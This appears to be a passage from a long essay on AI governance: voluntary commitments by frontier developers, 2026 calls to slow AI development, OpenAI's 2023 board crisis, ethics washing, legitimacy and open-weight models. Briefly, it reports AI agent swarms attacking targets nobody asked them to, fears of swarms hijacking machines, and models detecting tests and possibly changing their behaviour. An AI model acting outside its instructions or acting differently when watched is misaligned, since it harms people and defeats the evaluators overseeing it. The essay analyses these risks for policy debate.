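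Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are there only because the state requires them. He expects evaluators who work beside much better-paid engineers either to apply for jobs at the company or to be no match for it, and he cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. His point about pay is a forecast, and published findings would give outsiders some way to test it. His point about the state is harder to answer, because a company that admits evaluators by choice can also send them away. Evaluators make it more likely that someone notices a broken promise, but they do not add a penalty for breaking it. Developers have a duty to test and disclose because of what they know, but that knowledge does not qualify them to judge themselves.

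### The pace of legislation

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the world now had to set in motion a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" to deal with risks that would compound quickly. Hassabis made a similar point in 2023, comparing AI with climate change, where countries took too long to coordinate. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he told The Guardian. The European Union's AI Act is a fair example of slow policymaking. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

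Some legislators agree that companies have to act first, even after passing laws themselves. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to coordinate, writing that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe.

Governments can move quickly when they use powers they already have. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively. But Nolan describes the 2026 interventions as having "few rules or transparency", and an official can stop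 a release within days without having any standard for when it is safe to resume. Slowness is therefore more a problem with detailed new statutes than with public authority in general. Companies have reason to act before such statutes pass, but the delay doesn't justify going without them.

### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" is the claim that when a company publishes a safety method or adopts a stricter rule, recruits, customers and journalists reward the company, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing out. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so.

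The history of safety frameworks fits this account. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. But the companies also had another reason to write them, because the British government had asked them to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. Amodei's promise to admit the evaluators is a clearer example. He made it on 12 September 2026, and two and a half hours later Altman called it "a great idea, and we will do the same". *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces Altman's post. This shows how quickly a promise can spread, although putting it into practice takes longer and requires more resources.

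Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. It builds ever stronger models so that its example will count, and rivals respond to both the example and the models. Anyone who shares Mowshowitz's view that even Anthropic's standards are far too low will consider this a bad trade. Amodei admits "a real tension" because a leader has more influence, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Those choices show that the company will make sacrifices for its principles, but not how much its success has sped up its rivals, and nobody has measured that effect against the gain in safety.

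Companies can also copy each other in lowering their standards, as they did when one after another accepted the Pentagon's terms. Amodei's race to the top should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see and that require little sacrifice compared with the goodwill they earn. Holding back a finished model for half a year is visible too, but the company would lose customers to a competitor, so the race to the top should be much less effective at encouraging such delays.

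### "If not us, someone worse"

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They started OpenAI with others that December. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments, arguing that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

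This reasoning works only if others would build comparable systems about as soon, they would take less care, and the careful company's arrival does not speed everyone up so much that the benefit disappears. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless company's most advanced system would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful company's would have a 5% chance. If only careless companies compete, the risk is 20%. If a careful company joins and has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the risk falls to 15%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and this raises each company's risk by half, the total comes to 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

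Some evidence suggests that other developers would go ahead if one held back. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public release of this kind of model by a few months at most.

The claim to be more careful than other developers is weaker because so many founders have made it. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as an alternative to Google. Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both Google and OpenAI, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, promising to keep its work away from short-term commercial pressure. Each founder may have been sincere, but they cannot all have been the careful exception, and together they added four laboratories to the race.

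The argument against pausing alone is most convincing for a company in the middle of a close field, whose departure would change little. It is least convincing for the leader, because nobody else is yet in a position to take the next step. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. That is true once the pause outlasts the leader's advantage, but a leader that is three months ahead can pause for up to three months without being overtaken.

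Amodei applies the same reasoning to China. He accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed more. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rules out even that. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His worry is a good reason not to fall behind, but a country can stay ahead without going as fast as it can. A developer is also still responsible for harm its model causes, even if a rival would otherwise have caused the same harm.

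### The statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023 that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Musk, who had incorporated xAI earlier that month.

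Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the letter. Altman said a few weeks later that it lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the letter's premise. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

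This reasonably answers the question of what alignment researchers, who work on making a system's goals match what its developers intend, would have done with six months. But the letter also proposed using the time to agree on shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, and to speed up work on regulation. Neither task needed a more capable model. In 2026 Amodei asked for much the same things, with less time to arrange them.

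Many of those who had declined to sign in March signed another text on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever all signed, together with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The sentence did not specify who should reduce the risk or how, so people who disagreed on other questions could easily sign it, and no signer had to change anything. It was valuable as a public record, because it made it hard for the head of a leading laboratory to dismiss extinction as a fantasy of outsiders.

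### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. According to Quartz, they called for a way for developers and governments to slow or pause frontier work together. The following week, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, proposed an international body that could coordinate a slowdown, Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

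On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, as did Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Willison also lists Sutskever. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

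The signers wanted outside help because AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down rather than that everyone race. But a company that slows down alone loses ground, so all of them keep racing unless each can verify that its rivals have slowed too.

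Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though without halting training. His first reason was that, since the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

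His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed the essay by that evening. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

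| Statement | What it asks for | What it commits its backers to |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems beyond GPT-4 | No pledge by signers, though the call covered their own companies |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk | Nothing |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow development | Nothing |
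| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Evaluators, limits agreed among democracies, global coordination | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators |
| Altman's reply | The same pacing in general terms | OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators |
| Replies by Musk and Hassabis | Support for the essay | Nothing |

None of these texts specifies a rate of progress, a date or a model that a company will hold back. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies. Amodei's partial answer is that an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break competition law, so he asked Washington for a narrow waiver. Constantin notes that the EU could not grant one because it abolished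 individual exemptions in 2004.

However, competition law does not stop one company from slowing down by itself. OpenAI did so briefly that summer. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced it to pause its own model training, according to Axios. The pause shows that a company can slow down alone, and that the obstacle is how much it would lose by doing so. A company loses far less from a short pause after an accident than from giving up a lead, so companies may still need each other's cooperation for a longer pause. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei described some further voluntary measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise.

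### Warning of a danger while building it

Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026. He said that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). Many people share the suspicion behind his criticism, that someone who truly believed AI could kill everyone would not build it.

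The suspicion is logically mistaken, because a person can consistently think that a technology is dangerous, that others will build it regardless, and that taking part will reduce the danger. Whether these beliefs are true depends on the facts about rivals and speed. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But he has not said what evidence would persuade him, and the judgement would fall to a company with a great deal to lose by stopping.

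The charge is stronger against particular decisions. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". In its June plan, OpenAI asked for the ability to slow frontier development, but it also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals. That would speed up the process that its chief scientist, Pachocki, said called for "extreme caution". Pachocki also warned that every laboratory's methods for aligning and monitoring its models were too weak for full-speed scaling to go on much longer (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*). OpenAI could answer that it needs automated researchers for safety work, but the same system will improve capabilities unless someone decides how to divide its time.

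Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made a similar complaint about Anthropic in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. He proposed that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it, and he said Anthropic had chosen the opposite. Howard does not want a slowdown, and his rule would not produce one, because the second-placed company could use the best model to build a better one. Still, a leading company could adopt this form of restraint immediately, without a treaty or a waiver. A company that calls for restraint should explain why it has not adopted the forms already available to it.

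### Where voluntary action ends

Most people who hold this view do not think self-restraint is enough. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" and proposed a licensing agency for the most capable models. In July 2026, he wanted government, not any one company, to control the tools for pacing AI and the decisions about using them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Testing would also eventually become compulsory under the standards body that Hassabis proposed that month. OpenAI has since promised to work with other developers on shared standards "with or without government support".

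Amodei has been most explicit about the limits of self-regulation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a January essay on the risks he expected from powerful AI, he wrote that competition would make it ever harder for companies to concentrate on the danger of systems acting outside human control. "I believe the only solution is legislation", he wrote, as quoted by Lockwood. Elsewhere in the essay he gave the reason, which is that AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain it at all, according to the extract in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

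By June, Anthropic's CEO wanted mandatory testing and a legal power for the government to block dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November he outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader power to control the pace of frontier AI development. He wants US states to be able to set stricter rules. He also thinks companies that obey the law should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

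On this account, a developer should act alone wherever doing so would not give the lead to a rival that has made no commitments. This includes testing its models, publishing the results and giving outsiders access. The leading developers exclude the most important measure, slowing frontier development, because they believe it would give up that lead.

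## The case for outside regulation

Amodei and Altman both expect law to eventually replace voluntary commitments. Supporters of outside regulation do not want developers to set the rules in the meantime, and they often give three reasons without distinguishing them: developers stand to profit from breaking their promises, many of the promises demand so little that keeping them changes nothing, and even a well-behaved private company has no right to decide which risks the public should bear.

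These reasons call for different remedies. Penalties can correct a bad incentive, and exact wording backed by sanctions can make an empty promise specific and enforceable, but neither gives a company authority over people who never agreed to its decisions.

### Incentives and the OpenAI board

The best-known evidence for the argument from incentives is OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023. The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the robotics engineer Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It controlled the company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details.

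Altman had already tried to remove Toner from the board after she co-authored a research paper that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, according to OODA Loop, a technology news service that cites Bloomberg. The paper was about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 90% of the employees threatened to quit. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. According to IMD, a Swiss business school, three of the four directors who had voted against him (Sutskever, McCauley and Toner) lost their seats.

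Six months later, in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, published in The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that governments had to build effective rules for AI companies. They wrote that they had dismissed Altman to save OpenAI's system of self-government, because his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and safety procedures. OpenAI had a public mission and an unusual legal structure to protect it, and they reasoned that if it could not govern itself under the pressure of profit, other companies could not be expected to. In a talk the same year, Toner also called for outside auditors so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework".

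Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, rejected this account in a reply in the same magazine. They cited a law firm's review, based on more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews, which found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot weigh its findings against the former directors' account.

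The argument from incentives holds despite this dispute, because it depends less on why the directors acted than on why they failed. They had undisputed legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the company needed its staff and investors more than it needed its board. Directors who had acted purely for safety would have faced the same threat. Still, a single case cannot show that every such board would lose. The four directors never explained to employees what Altman had done, and a board that had prepared its case might have kept more of them on its side. It is also impossible to tell how much of the staff's support for Altman came from loyalty and how much from their interest in the share sale.

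### Russell, Bengio and Hinton on commercial pressure

Three of the most senior researchers in AI argue for outside regulation without relying on OpenAI's example. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that the "invisible hand" of the market would not keep people safe, and that only government regulation could force large companies to do more safety research. In April 2025 he complained to CBS that the companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any already.

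In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, which develops AI meant to be safe by design. He made it a non-profit to insulate it from commercial pressure. OpenAI's founders started as a non-profit for the same reason, and LawZero will face the same difficulty they did if its work ever needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review supported by many governments. Its February 2026 edition found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary.

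Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that the head of each AI company would probably like to disarm, but that investors would replace any who did so alone. He called it a dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette" with everyone on earth.

The three men agree on much of the remedy. In a May 2024 article in *Science*, they and other researchers proposed that developers of the most capable systems should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and that governments should be ready to license development and halt it if necessary. In October 2025 all three signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

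A law that binds every developer would add fines and also reduce the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release for safety, because rivals would have to wait too. Even without a law, companies have some commercial reasons to be careful, since an accident can lose them customers and bring lawsuits. The argument from incentives therefore depends on whether the pressure to move quickly is stronger than these reasons for care, and companies' conduct can be evidence for or against it.

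### Ethics washing

A company can also keep its promises without changing anything. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, complained that governments and companies were treating ethics as the easy alternative to law. He described a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which had been shared without a legal basis, and took no responsibility for DeepMind's part in it. Wagner also asked why the European Commission was drafting ethics guidelines based on fundamental rights when it could simply enforce those rights.

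Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

- The organisation involves everyone with a stake in the matter, early and regularly.
- Someone independent can oversee it from outside.
- It explains openly why it took its decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them over others.
- It does not use ethics as a substitute for human rights.
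- It states how its commitments relate to the law and what happens if the two conflict.

The four points of the 2026 White House accord clearly address only one of these, outside oversight, through the auditor or evaluator that each company promised.

Accusations of ethics washing often turn into arguments about sincerity, which outsiders can rarely settle. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) avoid this by defining ethics washing through behaviour, as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. Under this definition, a company that behaves badly but makes no ethical claims is not ethics washing.

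They apply this definition to ethics offices and, drawing on an older theory of how departments gain influence, set three conditions for an office to have power inside its organisation: it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, it is hard to replace, and other departments' work depends on it. Google's short-lived advisory council, whose unpaid outside members could offer only non-binding advice, had no such power. OpenAI's 2023 board had much more formal power but was weak on the second condition, because OpenAI could replace most of its directors in a few days but could not have replaced nine-tenths of its staff.

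### Why principles work better in medicine

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many had settled on a list much like the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this resemblance was misleading, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

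Doctors are supposed to share the aim of putting the patient's interests first, and the law often makes this a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act for someone else's benefit. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. They answer to managers and shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users or of the people their systems make decisions about.

Doctors also have a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and later codes responded to particular atrocities, as the Nuremberg Code did to Nazi experiments. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits, and they may never see the people their systems harm.

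Mittelstadt's third difference between medicine and AI development is in their methods for applying principles. Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and past cases to help them turn a general principle into a decision about one patient. A developer who promises "fairness" has to choose among conflicting meanings of the word, usually without any accepted procedure for choosing. As a result, people who agree on the principle discover that they disagree about its meaning only when someone has to build the system.

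Doctors can lose their licences and patients can sue them, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working.

Developers have narrowed the gap in method since 2019, as their safety frameworks are far more specific than a promise to be fair. The other three differences remain largely as Mittelstadt described them. Doctors still write many of their own standards, while courts and licensing bodies enforce them. Medicine is therefore closer to co-regulation than to pure self-regulation or direct government control, so his comparison does not favour direct government control. Mittelstadt recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems and extending ethical scrutiny from individual engineers to their employers' business models.

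### An experiment with a code of ethics

If written principles guide conduct, people who have just read them should decide differently from people who have not. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer.

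The researchers divided the participants at random. They told one group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other that the association's code was the backbone, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then answered 11 dilemmas, seven of them based on posts in an online forum for programmers. In one, participants could choose to copy company data to a personal drive to finish work at home, choose to stay late at the office, or say they were unsure.

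The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at the material.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who did not, but even this gap was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of dilemmas tested. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants reported what they would do, with no salary or deadline at stake.

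One unplanned result was more encouraging. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen emissions scandal in a dilemma about software that cheats an inspection, and none of them said they would write the software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to write it. The researchers had not assigned this knowledge at random, so the difference may have arisen because more conscientious students followed the news more closely.

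Mittelstadt cites a broader analysis of earlier research which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes worked only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Together, the studies support the argument that statements of values are empty when nobody enforces them. They are much weaker evidence against a framework that assigns staff to run tests and requires a manager's approval before release.

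### Who has the right to decide

Even if a developer had excellent safeguards and always kept its word, critics who argue from legitimacy would object that nobody had authorised it to set rules for everyone else. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates legitimacy from alignment because a system can behave safely while people still dispute who may set its goals. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully.

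Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms gave people new ways to speak and organise, but users came to question why a handful of companies should control public debate. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. This can make individual decisions fairer, but it cannot justify Meta's holding such power. Abiri sees the same problem in the "constitutions" that AI companies write to govern how their models behave. He proposes making such rules in institutions that people already recognise, explaining them in familiar terms, and giving people an impartial way to challenge them.

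Because Abiri defines legitimacy through belief, a popular company could have legitimacy that an unpopular government lacks. The evidence on public opinion is mixed for supporters of state regulation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), recent polling suggests that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts both to companies' self-assessments and to direct testing by the government.

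Rost's version of the argument does not depend on popularity. He rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria from political theory. The table gives his ratings for voluntary commitments and, for comparison, two public regimes.

| Criterion | Question | Voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | FDA rules on AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the people affected get reasons they could reasonably accept? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
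| Accountability | Can an independent body observe conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the system? | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected effectively challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it effectively? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
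| Institutional resilience | Does oversight survive if one part fails? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination best explains the objection to letting a well-meaning company regulate itself. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does so. A developer that can release a risky model whenever it likes has this kind of power over the public. Its good intentions make it less likely to misuse that power, but they do not give anyone else a say in whether the model is released.

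Rost gives more practical reasons for the other low ratings. Companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results, and if a company's internal safety system fails, no outside system takes over. He gives companies some credit on corrigibility because several have held back models after their own tests, though he accepts that another analyst might rate them as failing here too. The export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models in 2026 did correct a developer from outside, but the intervention was too opaque to add much legitimacy.

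Rost stresses that these ratings are one person's judgements, and he runs an institute devoted to governing advanced AI. The legitimacy rating also follows almost directly from his definition. On his scale, an arrangement is failing if private actors wield quasi-governmental authority without democratic authorisation, so no pure form of self-regulation could pass. The table is therefore a careful statement of the legitimacy argument, not independent evidence for it. The accountability and resilience ratings depend more on facts, and could improve if companies let embedded evaluators publish freely.

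A defender of voluntary commitments could answer that a legislature that knows about AI and chooses not to regulate it has indirectly authorised the companies to regulate themselves. This is plausible where legislators have debated the question and voted, but less so where they have merely failed to agree or where officials and executives have negotiated promises in private. The president's signature gives the 2026 accord some connection to an elected office, but Congress did not vote on it and the public had no formal role in writing it.

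People who doubt company authority do not always favor a regulatory agency. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas were alarmed that OpenAI's fate had rested with four directors who barely explained themselves. But they also distrusted "the sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation", and put more hope in corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests.

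### Expertise, bad rules and the uses of company ethics

Opponents of outside regulation often argue that governments do not understand the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly agrees, noting that private auditors can offer specialised skills and higher salaries, and can expand more easily than agencies. It proposes that these auditors check companies' compliance and that regulators hold the companies to account. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, shows that expertise is only part of the problem. Rost rates the institute as failing on corrigibility because it cannot demand access to a model or block a release, whatever its tests find.

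Rost cites research in which frontier models could tell with nearly 80% accuracy whether they were being tested, and he warns that they may change their behaviour as a result. Compulsory testing would not solve this problem, but developers' own testers face it too, so it is a poor reason to leave testing to developers.

The shortage of expertise is a serious objection to the argument from incentives, because a regulator that cannot judge a model cannot tell when a company has cut corners. It is not an objection to the argument from legitimacy. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Rost discusses, held that democratic procedures have an authority that superior knowledge cannot replace. Similarly, a surgeon who knows more than the patient still needs the patient's consent to operate.

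Another reply is that badly designed rules can do more harm than the companies would. The Mercatus Center's 2020 chapter *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation* points out that the possibility of harm does not show that a proposed remedy will work or that its benefits will outweigh its drawbacks. Large developers can also afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up cannot, so they may welcome rules that keep competitors out. Toner and McCauley shared this worry. They warned legislators against rules that protect early leaders and suggested that Altman's calls for regulation might serve OpenAI's interests.

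This reply is strongest against the step from "companies have bad incentives" to "governments should regulate", because the same incentives can lead companies to influence the people who write the law. It also somewhat weakens the legitimacy argument, since rules drafted by the leading developers have a weak claim to represent the public. But it is a poor defence of voluntary commitments, because those developers write them too.

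Better-designed regulation can answer part of the objection. The FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can update the device within the plan's limits without a new review, but changes beyond those limits need fresh approval. Rost suggests a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which a change outside agreed limits would automatically involve the regulator. Companies' own safety frameworks already resemble such plans, but no outside body approves them.

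Bietti (2020), a critic of the industry, agrees in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that companies use the language of ethics to fend off regulation. But she objects to critics who then treat ethics itself as public relations, a rival to political organising, or a pastime for academics. In her view, moral philosophy is a way of examining any practice, including regulation, and does not commit anyone to self-regulation. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticism of AI can let the rest of society avoid its own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

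Bietti's point limits the argument from emptiness. A company's ethical work can fail to restrain it and still help people think about what the company should do or what a law should require. The point doesn't affect the other two arguments, because careful moral reasoning doesn't remove the profit from breaking a promise or give the reasoner authority over the public. Even a weak statement can give critics a standard to judge a company by. When Turner resigned over Google's Pentagon contract, he could cite a pledge that the company's leaders had signed eight years earlier.

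## The case for narrower duties on developers

Executives who promise restraint and critics who want laws instead both place the main duties on developers, but some researchers and policy analysts think developers should have only limited ones. The same model can draft a wedding speech or a fraudulent invoice, so in their view harm depends mostly on who uses it, for what, and with which safeguards. They would leave most prevention to the companies that build products on the model and to the institutions that can limit the damage.

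### Regulating applications instead of research

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, wants governments to regulate how people use AI, but not research and development. While at Meta, he warned that rules on research would be counterproductive and could lead to regulatory capture, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He found it "incredibly arrogant" of leading companies to think that only they could develop AI safely.

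Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, points out in an article for his investment firm, AI Fund, that people can say what they want from a particular application. A medical device should be safe, and underwriting software should not discriminate. A regulator can test each product against that aim, but a general model has no single purpose to be tested against. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng applied this reasoning to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He objected that it might make developers liable if someone used their model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage, which no developer could rule out. The version the legislature passed required reasonable care, not a guarantee against such harm.

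LeCun's view of regulation supports his view of open release, which means publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download and run it. A developer that does this gives up control over what other people do with the model. If the law held the developer responsible for what those people did, it would have good reason to stop releasing weights. LeCun said of SB 1047 that without open models "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die", as The Nation (2024) reported in an article critical of such warnings.

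He had made a calmer case to the US Senate in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023). He argued that open release lets outside researchers find and fix flaws, and that people had already misused earlier technologies, for example for phishing. But he also said that companies should build and deploy their tools responsibly, that not every model should be open, and that the White House commitments of that year struck a reasonable balance. LeCun was speaking for Meta, which was releasing open models and had joined those commitments.

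LeCun in turn accuses his opponents of self-interest. In November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic denies having sought a ban. LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor published weights or take them back. Neither man's motives affect whether that is true. A regulator can order a carmaker to recall a faulty car, but publishing weights is irreversible, and only the developer decides whether to do it. Even a regime that regulates only applications therefore needs to impose some duty of care on developers when they release weights.

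### Why context matters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for looking beyond the developer to prevent misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. Their first example is a phishing email, which may tell an employee that a deadline is near and that they should open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model has no access to it, so a developer could stop its model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails altogether.

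Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model concerns ordinary biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly operate where attacks arrive, as email scanners and lists of blocked websites already do.

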